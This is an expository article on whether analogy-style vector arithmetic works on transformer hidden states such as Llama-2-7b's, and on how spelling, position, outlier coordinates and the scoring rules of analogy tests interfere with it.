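# Non-semantic interference in transformer hidden states, and subspaces where vector arithmetic works

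## Hidden states and word arithmetic

A large language model computes with vectors, lists of several thousand numbers that represent pieces of text. In 2013, a group at Google trained much simpler word vectors and found that adding and subtracting them could solve analogies. For example, the vector for Paris minus the vector for France plus the vector for Italy gives a vector whose nearest word is Rome. Does the same arithmetic work on the vectors inside a modern language model?

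Word arithmetic works on transformer hidden states only up to a point. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested it on Llama-2-7b, a model with roughly seven billion parameters whose weights Meta has published. Sums such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give Beijing, gave the right word 47% of the time with the raw vectors and 80% of the time after they filtered the vectors for word meaning. They attribute the difference to interference, which is error in a comparison of vectors caused by content irrelevant to the question. For example, the vector for Athens also reflects the word's spelling and its position in the sentence, which are irrelevant to finding Beijing.

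### Inside a transformer

Llama-2-7b is a transformer, like nearly every current language model. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries for Llama-2-7b, 128,000 for the later Llama-3-8b). A token can be a whole word, a fragment of one, or a single character. The model then looks up each token's vector, called its input embedding, in a table. A token has the same input embedding wherever it appears.

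The layers come next, and Llama-2-7b has 32 of them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the whole stack as a running sum, called the residual stream. At each token position, the sum starts as the input embedding. Every component in every layer reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back. The sum's value at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state, which some papers call a "residual-stream activation". In Llama-2-7b, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

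Two sorts of component do the adding:

- Attention heads move information between positions. For each position i, a head computes weights A_ij over that position and all the earlier ones, then adds W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j to the stream, where x_j is the hidden state at position j. The weights settle where the head copies from. The two learned matrices, W_V (value) and W_O (output), settle what it copies.
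- Feed-forward layers (MLPs in much of the literature) move nothing between positions. Each one takes the state at a single position, passes it through a bank of non-linear units and adds the result.

Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a component adds to the sum stays there unless a later component adds the opposite.

The model turns its final hidden state, h(x), into a prediction using a standard formula, which *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives. The probability that token y follows text x is proportional to exp(u(y) · h(x)), where u(y) is a learned vector for y, called its unembedding. Training adjusts all the weights together to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

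### Subspaces and projection

A head works with a small part of this space, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands, so two heads can write to separate parts of the same hidden state without interfering with each other. Such a part is called a subspace, which is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling. In ordinary three-dimensional space, a line or a plane through the origin is a subspace.

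Orthogonal projection keeps the part of a vector that lies inside a subspace and discards the part perpendicular to it. For example, the vector u = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and spans a line through the origin. To project x = (2, 1) onto that line, we compute the dot product u · x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and multiply u by it, which gives (1.2, 1.6). The discarded part is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to u.

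A different vector, (2.8, 0.4), projects to the same point because its dot product with u is also 1.68 + 0.32 = 2. If the kept direction held meaning and the discarded one held spelling, the two vectors would represent synonyms with different spellings. Projection would remove the difference in spelling, which is why the method is appealing for word arithmetic.

The projection onto a subspace with more than one dimension is the sum of the projections onto perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Projection is linear, so projecting a − b + b' gives the same result as projecting the three vectors first and then doing the arithmetic.

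The individual coordinates of a hidden state have no special status. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the entire residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect meaning to occupy, say, the first 500 of the 4,096 numbers, and a researcher who wants the part of a hidden state that carries meaning has to find its directions.

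### The word vectors of 2013

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method now called word2vec, which gives each word in the vocabulary a single vector, whatever the context. The vectors can be trained in two ways. Continuous bag-of-words averages the vectors of the four words before and the four words after a gap, and a classifier predicts the missing word from the average. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from a single word. Neither has a hidden layer, which reduced computation enough to train on billions of words of text.

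An earlier paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had already reported that King − Man + Woman comes out closest to Queen. The claim behind it is about pairs of words. Suppose (a, b) and (a', b') stand in the same relation, like (Athens, Greece) and (Beijing, China). Then

a − b = a' − b'

so that the four points form a parallelogram. Moving b' to the other side gives a recipe for the missing word: a' = a − b + b'. The equality never holds exactly in practice. One computes the right-hand side from the three operands a, b and b', and checks whether a' is the nearest word to the result.

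Mikolov and colleagues built a large test of this, with 8,869 semantic questions on topics such as capitals, currencies and family terms, and 10,675 grammatical ones such as "big is to bigger as small is to smaller". Only the exact word counted as correct. The best model, a skip-gram with 1,000-dimensional vectors trained on six billion words of Google News, scored 65.6%. They excluded the three words given in each question from the possible answers, and they used only single-token words, which ruled out names like New York. In one error, a smaller model given Japan and sushi as the example returned tapas for France.

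When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the difference vectors of ten example pairs instead of using just one, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. So even in these simple vectors, the difference between two words seems to contain their relation plus a good deal that is specific to those two words, and averaging removes some of that.

The 2013 result also depends on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, another set of word vectors, had a reported score of 75% on analogies but scored under 30% on a larger benchmark.

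### Features as directions that add up

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why subtracting one word's vector from another's would isolate a relation. In the version that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularized, each feature of the input (being a city, being Greek, being plural) has its own direction in activation space. A hidden state is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

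Suppose that is right, and that Athens is simply "Greek" + "capital city" and Greece is "Greek" + "country". Subtracting Greece from Athens cancels "Greek" and leaves "capital city" − "country". Adding China, which is "Chinese" + "country", gives "Chinese" + "capital city", or Beijing. But the real sum has many more terms, and the ones for spelling or grammar need not cancel.

The hypothesis combines claims that can be true or false independently. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah concedes that the earlier definition mixed up two of them. One is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single direction. The other is that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and a stronger feature is a longer vector. Olah thinks the second matters far more. The first looks false as a universal rule, since Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples. For example,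 GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires two dimensions. This is one reason to look for subspaces as well as single directions.

Whether a feature looks linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues describe an example from a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Nanda and co-workers trained linear probes, which are classifiers that apply a single matrix to a hidden state, to tell black stones from white, and the probes reached only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% on the same board state when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity means little without the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. It seems right to specify these for claims about word arithmetic too.

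### Which vector is the word?

Word2vec has one vector per word, but a transformer has a different hidden state at every token position and after every layer, so word arithmetic in a transformer requires choosing which hidden state to use for each word.

The input embeddings are an imperfect counterpart to word vectors because they belong to tokens, which are often not words. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. Valois and colleagues found that for most models, single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual dictionary (the share in running English text would be far higher, because common words tend to be short). A bigger vocabulary wouldn't solve this, because some units of meaning span several words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) had the same problem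 with word2vec in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. Combining "Air" and "Canada" doesn't give the meaning of the airline Air Canada, so they gave phrases their own vectors.

Researchers instead use the hidden state at the word's last token, partly because each position in this kind of model has access only to itself and what came before. At "Space", the model can't yet bring in facts about Seattle, because the next word might be "Jam" or "Station". The name is complete only at the last token of "Space Needle".

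Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a trace of this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained separate linear probes for each layer to recover the current token, the next one, or one of the three before it from a hidden state. They then ran the probes on factual prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama-2-7b. At the last token of the subject's name, the probes' accuracy on the preceding tokens fell rapidly in the early layers, and their accuracy on the current token fell too. The same drop appeared at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words in Wikipedia, but not at other tokens in the prompts. They call this erasure and interpret it as a by-product of the model replacing a string of fragments with a representation of the whole word.

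That's suggestive, though a failed probe only shows that one simple decoder can no longer find the token. The information might still be there in another form. The group also turned the drop into a score for picking out word-like units in text. On Wikipedia, 44.9% of the sequences it recovered for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or named entities, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8b. Some of the rest were longer set phrases, which would fit a model with a larger token vocabulary. The effect is real on average but a poor detector of individual words. The tests covered only English and Llama models.

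*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It uses activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activation on one input with its value on another to see whether the output changes. It traces the assembly of English words in Llama-2-7b to layer 1, where it happens in two stages. Attention carries a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one, and the feed-forward layer then combines it with what is already there. Twelve models from eight families showed the same two stages, spread over one to ten layers depending on how the model encodes position. Word arithmetic on hidden states from the very first layers may therefore use vectors that don't yet represent whole words.

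Feucht, Wallace and Bau therefore put a fixed phrase in front of every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" for cities and countries. They ran each word through Llama-2-7b separately and saved the hidden state at its last token after a chosen layer. "Athens", for instance, splits into "Ath" and "ens", so they saved the state at "ens". The phrase settles ambiguities; without it, the Brazilian "real" looks like an English adjective. It also does little harm to the arithmetic. If it adds the same vector c to every state, then (a + c) − (b + c) + (b' + c) equals a − b + b' + c, and the target a' also becomes a' + c.

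### What next-token training rewards

The last-token state need not be a clean vector of meaning. Feucht and colleagues note on their project page that today's models learn to predict the next token, not to produce embeddings for others to use. The training signal depends on hidden states only through the output probabilities, so training doesn't favor an arrangement in which analogies form parallelograms over any other that predicts equally well.

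Later layers read a hidden state through learned matrices, which can ignore whole directions. For example, a large spelling component adds nothing to a head's output if the head's value matrix maps it to zero. The arithmetic test measures the distance or angle between complete vectors, so the component along every direction affects the result according to its size, and content that is harmless to the model can still ruin the comparison.

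The training objective seems to affect whether parallelograms appear, but it can't be the full explanation, since word2vec wasn't trained to produce them either. Mikolov and colleagues compared four kinds of model trained on the same data with 640-dimensional vectors. On the semantic questions, word vectors from a recurrent network that predicted the next word scored 9%, those from a feed-forward next-word predictor scored 23%, and skip-gram's scored 55%. The gap was much smaller on the grammatical questions (36%, 53% and 59%). The comparison isn't clean, because the architectures differ too, and the bag-of-words model, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, scored only 24% on the semantic questions.

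However, Jiang and co-workers, whose work Lee and colleagues review, argue on theoretical grounds that the softmax formula and the usual training loss themselves push representations towards linear structure. Their argument concerns the final hidden state, which is multiplied directly by the unembedding vectors, so it does not guarantee linear structure in earlier layers.

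## What a hidden state carries besides word meaning

Much of what a hidden state holds is unrelated to the word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues use "boat" as an example. The word refers to something that floats on water and carries people, but it is also a lowercase, singular English noun that begins with b and rhymes with "coat". All of this can help a model predict text. For example, the next line might have to rhyme with "boat".

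Some researchers measure this extra content by training a linear probe and testing how accurately it recovers a property from the state. Others measure how much of the vector's length the property accounts for. A probe can detect a property from a tiny component of the vector, but distances and angles between vectors depend mostly on the large components. So a high probe score shows that spelling or sound is present, but not that there is enough of it to make vector arithmetic fail on an analogy.

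### Spelling and sound

Word arithmetic provides some evidence that hidden states carry spelling. Analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing came out right about 30% of the time on raw Llama-2-7b states. Feucht and colleagues raised that to about 80% with a "token lens", a filter built from the weights of attention heads that copy literal tokens. A linear filter can't add information about a word, so the raw states must already contain its written form, arranged regularly enough for addition and subtraction to work. The test doesn't isolate spelling, though, because "-ing" changes a word's grammar as well as its letters.

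*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes probes of a small model whose hidden states have 512 numbers. The model uses multi-head latent attention, in which the heads copy content from a compressed, 128-number version of each state. At layer 12, probes for part of speech and named entities did almost as well on the compressed vector as on the full state, but probes for the token's identity, its position and the next token did much better on the full state. This suggests that the full state carries a good deal of token-specific information that the heads don't copy. However, some of the gap may arise because thousands of tokens are harder to tell apart with 128 numbers than with 512.

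Language models represent sound too, although they train only on text. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a linear probe to predict which of 44 English phonemes (units of sound) a word contains, using only the word's input embedding from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The probe got the phonemes right for about 96% of single-token words. The same kind of probe reached 42% on randomly generated embeddings, which contain no phonetic information.

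The model also uses this information. Each row of the probe's matrix is a direction for one phoneme. McLaughlin and colleagues asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet", subtracted the direction for its "ee" vowel from the embedding, and added the direction for the vowel in "bet". As they made the change larger, the model's answers tended to switch to words with the new vowel.

Hidden states still carry information about a word's sound about three-quarters of the way through the model. McLaughlin and colleagues used activation patching to find the attention heads that matter for rhyming. On a scale where 1 means that patching fully restores the right rhyme, one head in layer 12 scored 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the next component and 0.002 on average. The head attends to the word that needs a rhyme and copies something about its sound to the end of the prompt. For "clean", the tokens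 it promoted included a Hindi one pronounced "een", so the head doesn't seem to be matching Latin letters alone. None of these experiments measured how much of the hidden state's length comes from sound.

### Predictions of the next word

A hidden state at "Athens" also contains information about what might follow "Athens". This is clearest in the last layer, where the model turns the state directly into next-token probabilities.

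Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked for outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with extreme values on most inputs. They ran eight models on 50,000 fragments of Wikipedia text and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in its layer. Llama-3-8b had 12 outliers among 4,096 coordinates. Setting those 12 to zero cut the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.2% to 41.8%, while zeroing 12 random coordinates changed it by no more than 0.1%.

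Macocco and colleagues then kept only the 12 outlier dimensions. The model predicted 150 different tokens across the whole dataset, instead of about 8,000, and most of its predictions were "in", a comma or an opening bracket. They conclude that outlier dimensions make the model predict common words by default, and that the other dimensions can override this. Five of the eight models fit this account well. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, removing the outliers barely changed accuracy.

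Most of these coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers, so they are a good reason to avoid word arithmetic on the last layer, but a weaker reason to avoid it on the middle layers.

### Position and context

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how much of a hidden state depends on where the token stands. They split the state at position t of text c into four parts:

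h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average of all the states. The position part, pos(t), is the average state at position t across all texts, minus μ. The context part, ctx(c), is the average state across all positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains of a state after subtracting μ, pos(t) and ctx(c).

For example, suppose one coordinate has the values 5 and 7 at the two positions of one text, and 1 and 3 at the same positions of another. The overall average is 4. The averages by position are 3 and 5, so the position parts are −1 and +1. The averages by text are 6 and 2, so the context parts are +2 and −2. The first value is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5, with no residual.

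Real hidden states have residuals, which must carry most of an individual word's meaning, because the context part is the same for every word in a text and mainly reflects the text's topic. The split is therefore better for removing position than for isolating word meaning.

The table gives the results, averaged over each model's layers. Size compares the position parts with the whole states (after subtracting μ), on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap is the average cosine similarity between position parts and context parts, which is 0 if they are perpendicular.

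| Model | Text | Size of position part | Dimensions it occupies | Overlap with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText | 0.84 | 11 | 0.05 |
| BERT | OpenWebText | 0.78 | 13 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | OpenWebText | 0.30 | 10 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | OpenWebText | 0.14 | 9 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 | WikiText | 0.07 | 9 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 | GitHub | 0.21 | 9 | 0.19 |

Position makes up a large part of GPT-2's hidden states but a small part of Llama 2's, probably because the two models encode it differently. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the input embedding, which puts position directly into the residual stream. Llama 2 uses rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention heads compare and add nothing to the stream. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports a stronger effect in encoders, which read text in both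 directions. In its experiments, encoders with relative position schemes didn't keep structural information in their hidden states.

Song and Zhong describe position and context as nearly orthogonal, which would make position easy to project out. This description fits GPT-2 well but Llama 2 less well, since the cosines of 0.19 to 0.32 in the table are far above the 0.01 or so typical of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) argues that no choice of subspace can completely separate position from content, because there is more than one way to extract a positional part from attention scores. An imperfect projection can still improve word arithmetic, though, and automatic searches have also found subspaces that mostly track position.

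The fixed phrase in Feucht and colleagues' set-up controls for most of this. Every word starts at the same position, but "Athens" has two tokens, so its last token is one position later than a one-token word. This probably causes little error, because the position component is small in Llama 2 and Song and Zhong found that it changes smoothly from one position to the next.

The fixed phrase matters more for controlling for context. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the states of the same word in different sentences in three early models (ELMo, BERT and GPT-2). On average, a single fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variation in the word's states, after correcting for how similar random words are. If the states for Athens and Greece came from different sentences, the difference between them would also include much information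 about those sentences.

### A few very large coordinates

That correction was necessary because hidden states for unrelated words can look almost identical. Similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Ethayarajh found that two random words in GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property called anisotropy.

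In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine between hidden states. They could do this because a dot product is a sum with one term per coordinate. Between one and five coordinates dominated the average in every transformer they tested. In two layers of XLNet, a model from 2019, a single coordinate contributed more than 99%.

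For example, the vectors u = (10, 1, 0) and v = (10, 0, 1) are perpendicular if we ignore the first coordinate, but including it makes their cosine 100/101, or 0.99. The vector w = (2, 1, 0) differs from u only in the first coordinate, yet its cosine with u is 21/√505, or 0.93. A search for u's nearest neighbour by cosine would therefore return v instead of w.

The real numbers in XLNet's final layer are more extreme. The largest coordinate averages 180, while the other 767 average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the others add up to about 460. Two states whose other coordinates were unrelated would still have a cosine of about 32,400/32,860, or 0.986.

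A large coordinate distorts cosine similarity most when it varies from word to word. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The result was 99.8% for word2vec with one coordinate removed, 23% for GPT-2's final layer with three removed, and 3% for XLNet's final layer with one removed. Cosine similarity in the GPT-2 and XLNet layers therefore depended mostly on a few coordinates.

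They corrected for this by standardizing each coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines between words then matched human judgments of similarity better in almost every layer. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it leaves the variance unchanged. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) measured such dimensions in nineteen text encoders. Removing them showed that they cause the difference in performance between cosine and rank-based measures.

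### Massive activations

Timkey and van Schijndel also noticed that the large coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first token of a text. Later work calls the most extreme cases "massive activations" and treats them separately. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), they first appear in layer 2 of Llama-2-7b and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and occur in fixed coordinates, such as 788, 1384 and 4062 in a Llama model.

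Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the first token is so prone to massive activations. It can attend only to itself, so the attention heads apply the same linear map to it whatever the text. This turns its state towards a particular direction, and an early feed-forward layer strongly amplifies states that point that way. When they tried every vocabulary entry in first position, 99.65% of Llama-2-7b's entries and 98.4% of Qwen 2.5 7B's developed massive activations. After that, the states of different tokens had cosine similarities close to 1 with one another.

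*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-4B. The values arise in layer 7, and the first token's state then keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the trigger to one coordinate of the feed-forward layer's input.

Llama models normally put a special start marker in the first position, before the text. Qwen3-4B doesn't, so a one-token word fed to it alone would take the first position and have almost the same state as any other one-token word. Putting a phrase in front of the word avoids this problem for word arithmetic.

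Researchers disagree about whether massive activations do anything useful. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters and found that an extra normalization step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 without making predictions worse. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a model with a separate, protected channel for its answer. Massive activations returned in whichever channel the model used for output. The paper presents this as evidence that they have a function. Both results could be right, because the experiments changed different parts of the architecture.

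### Large directions can hold little information

Newer models also have high average cosines. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the layers where each model's languages seemed to mix most, the average cosine between random states ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

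Qwen3-8B was at the top of that range. In one such layer, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance in its states. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to tell which of ten languages a state came from. Across the layers with this pattern, probes that used only the dominant directions did no better than chance, while probes that used the remaining directions were 96–99% accurate. The result was the same for BLOOM-7.1B and SmolLM3-3B.

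So looking for meaning by keeping the directions with the most variance, as principal component analysis (PCA) does by default, would be a mistake, because in these layers it would have discarded almost all the information about language.

### Superposition

Even a filter that completely removed spelling, sound and position would leave some error, because features of meaning also interfere with each other. A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

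For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane can represent three features. Each pair of directions has a cosine of −0.5, so a state that contains only the first feature, at strength 1, also appears to contain the second at strength −0.5.

The overlaps can be much smaller in a large space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/64. If 100 unrelated features are present at strength 1, their overlaps with any one direction partly cancel and leave an error of about √100/64, or 0.16. The 100 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many features a typical Llama-2-7b state contains. Projecting onto the direction of interest doesn't remove this error, because the projection keeps the part of the other features that lies along that direction.

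### How each kind of content affects an analogy

Whether any of this content spoils an analogy depends on how it varies between words.

Content shared by all words does the least harm. Like the fixed phrase, it shifts the sum a − b + b' and the target a' by the same amount. A large shared coordinate C pushes all the cosines towards 1 but doesn't scramble their ranking. When C is much larger than everything else, the cosine of two states is approximately 1 − D²/(2C²), where D is the distance between them in the remaining coordinates, so the nearest neighbour is still the word with the smallest D. This fits Holmström and colleagues' finding that subtracting the mean state changed a nearest-neighbour measure of how much languages mix by only 0.003 on average.

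There is a limit, because the remaining differences can become too small to measure reliably. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses cosines between hidden states to compare how twelve models arrange emotions. The base version of Gemma-3 1B had an average cosine of 0.997, and its correlations with the other models were only 0.17 to 0.25. The instruction-tuned version had an average cosine of 0.982, and its correlations with the other models, excluding the base version, were 0.53 to 0.63. The paper attributes the low figures to measurement error, although instruction tuning may have changed more than the anisotropy.

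Content specific to each word is more harmful because it doesn't cancel. The spelling of Athens minus the spelling of Greece plus the spelling of China doesn't give the spelling of Beijing. Sound doesn't cancel either, nor do large coordinates that vary between tokens. Researchers have also found word length in Gemma-2-2b, syntax in DeepSeek-V3 and prompt format in function vectors (sums of attention-head outputs that make a model perform a task). Subtracting the mean doesn't remove such differences, but a projection can if they lie in separate directions from meaning.

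Non-semantic content is hardest to deal with when it correlates with meaning. Most English plural nouns end in s, so a direction for the final s will tend to overlap with one for "more than one". In Feucht and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7b, pluralizing nouns worked with both a filter for word meaning and the token lens. Changing the verb "search" to "searches" worked only with the token lens, perhaps because a verb's ending marks agreement more than meaning. Word frequency may pose a similar problem, because some kinds of word are much more common than others. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Mu and Viswanath that the dominant directions in word vectors encode frequency.

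In these cases, a projection can't remove the unwanted content without also removing some of the meaning. If the directions for "plural" and "ends in s" have a cosine of 0.6, projecting out the spelling leaves the plural direction with √(1 − 0.36), or 80%, of its length. But if the spelling is left in, an analogy between plurals could succeed on the letter s alone.

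## Why the arithmetic fails on raw hidden states, and how success is scored

Suppose that the hidden state of a word w is the sum of three parts:

x(w) = m(w) + n(w) + c

Here m(w) is the meaning that the analogy is about, n(w) is everything else that is specific to the word, such as its spelling, and c is a constant that all the words share. Suppose also that the meanings form a perfect parallelogram, so that m(a) − m(b) = m(a') − m(b'). The arithmetic produces a vector that we can call the query, q = a − b + b'. It misses the right answer, a', by

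q − a' = n(a) − n(b) + n(b') − n(a')

The meanings and c cancel, but the word-specific content of all four words remains, so the arithmetic can fail even when the meanings fit perfectly.

### What cancels and what doesn't

A shared constant shifts the query and every candidate by the same vector, so it doesn't change which word is nearest by distance. But it can change which word has the highest cosine similarity, because cosine depends on directions from the origin.

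For example, suppose the query is (1, 1) and the candidates are (3, 3) and (1, 0). The second candidate is closer, at a distance of 1 compared with 2.8, but the first has the higher cosine, 1 compared with 0.71. Now add (10, 0) to all three vectors. The distances don't change, but the cosines become 0.991 and 0.996, so the second candidate now has the higher cosine too.

Word-specific content affects both measures. In the made-up example below, the first two coordinates represent meaning (the word's country and whether it is a capital) and the third represents spelling. The query is Athens − Greece + China = (1, 1, 3).

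| Word | Coordinates | Distance from query | Distance without the spelling axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | (0, 0, 0) | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Athens | (0, 1, 2) | 1.4 | 1 |
| China | (1, 0, 1) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Beijing | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Tokyo | (2, 1, 3) | 1 | 1 |

Tokyo is the nearest word to the query. The query has Beijing's meaning coordinates, but its spelling coordinate is 2 − 0 + 1 = 3, while Beijing's is 0. If we project out the spelling axis, the query becomes (1, 1) and Beijing becomes the nearest word.

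The result also depends on which words the test allows as answers. If Tokyo weren't a candidate, the nearest word would be Athens, which is one of the operands. If the operands were also excluded, the nearest word would be Beijing, at a distance of 3, and the same vectors would be scored as correct.

### Why the nearest word is often an operand

Operands have an advantage over every other word because the query already contains their word-specific content. To see how large this advantage can be, suppose each word's irrelevant content is random noise, independent across words, with mean zero and variance s² in each of d dimensions. Suppose also that the meanings still form a perfect parallelogram, and let D be the length of the meaning offset, m(a) − m(b).

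- The difference between the query and the right answer contains the noise of four words. Each contributes ds² to the expected squared distance, which is therefore 4ds².
- The difference between the query and the operand b' is a − b, because b' cancels completely. The expected squared distance is D² + 2ds².

So the right answer is closer on average only if D² is greater than 2ds².

For example, let D² = 100 and s² = 0.1. In 4,096 dimensions, the threshold, 2ds², is 819. The expected squared distance is 1,638 to the right answer and 919 to b', so b' is much closer. Now suppose a projection keeps only 256 dimensions, which contain the whole meaning offset. D² is still 100, but the projection has removed fifteen-sixteenths of the noise, so the threshold falls to 51. The expected squared distance is now 102 to the right answer and 151 to b', so the right answer is closer.

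The condition for the operand a is similar. The query minus a is b' − b, so the right answer is closer to the query than a is only if E² is greater than 2ds², where E is the distance in meaning between b and b' (Greece and China). The right answer is always closer on average than b is, because the query already contains −b, and subtracting b again doubles its noise.

This model is idealised. The irrelevant content of real words isn't independent (Greece and Greek share most of their letters), and its variance differs greatly between dimensions. A real projection also usually loses some of the meaning.

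We can also state the condition for b' without assuming anything about noise. The example's offset is o = a − b, and the true offset is o' = a' − b'. The query is closer to a' than to b' when |o − o'|² < |o|², which simplifies to 2 o·o' > |o'|². If the offsets have equal length, their cosine must be greater than 0.5, so the angle between them must be under 60 degrees. In the model above, the cosine is about D²/(D² + 2ds²), or 0.11 in the full space and 0.66 in the 256 dimensions.

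Real offsets fall well short of 0.5. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derived an equivalent condition for cosine similarity. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, they found that the average cosine between offsets of the same relation was between 0.03 and 0.30, depending on the type of relation. In such a space, b' should usually be nearer to the query than the right answer is.

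*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) found this with skip-gram vectors trained on web text and Wikipedia. Linzen ran the 2013 analogy questions, allowing any word in the vocabulary as an answer. The nearest word was b' in 93% of cases, a in 5%, and never b. The model above predicts that b should rarely be nearest. It also explains why b' is nearest more often than a, if a city and its country are closer in meaning than two different countries. Llama-2-7b also makes operand errors on some tasks.

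### Leaving the operands out

Most later tests follow the 2013 rule of excluding the operands from the possible answers. Linzen argues that if a solver needs this rule built in, its success is weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged, though he notes that any person who understood the task would exclude the operands too.

Three studies have measured how much the rule matters. *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) used GloVe vectors and the 2013 questions. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) used GloVe and the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). Fournier and colleagues used BATS with six sets of vectors, including the input embeddings of GPT-2. BATS has 98,000 questions about 40 relations, divided equally into inflections (student and students), derivations (bake and baker), encyclopedic relations (Athens and Greece)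 and lexicographic relations (sofa and couch).

| Source | Vectors | Questions | Operands excluded | Operands allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schluter | GloVe | 2013 test | 71.9% | 19.4% |
| Rogers and colleagues | GloVe | BATS, all | 26.1% | 6.0% |
| Rogers and colleagues | GloVe | BATS, inflections | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| Fournier and colleagues | word2vec | BATS, inflections | 68.6% | 9.9% |
| Fournier and colleagues | word2vec | BATS, encyclopedic | 19.8% | 20.3% |
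| Fournier and colleagues | GPT-2 embeddings | BATS, inflections | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| Fournier and colleagues | GPT-2 embeddings | BATS, derivations | 35.9% | 24.8% |

Allowing the operands as answers usually removes most of the score, but the right word often still ranks near the top. When Rogers and colleagues allowed them, GloVe's top-ranked word was right for 6.0% of the BATS questions, but the right word was in the top three for 34.0%.

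Some encyclopedic questions have an operand as their answer. For example, snow is to white as sugar is to white. Rogers and colleagues point out that excluding operands makes such questions impossible to answer, and that they occur in BATS relations such as a thing and its colour or a country and its language. This probably explains why word2vec's score on encyclopedic questions didn't fall when Fournier and colleagues allowed operands.

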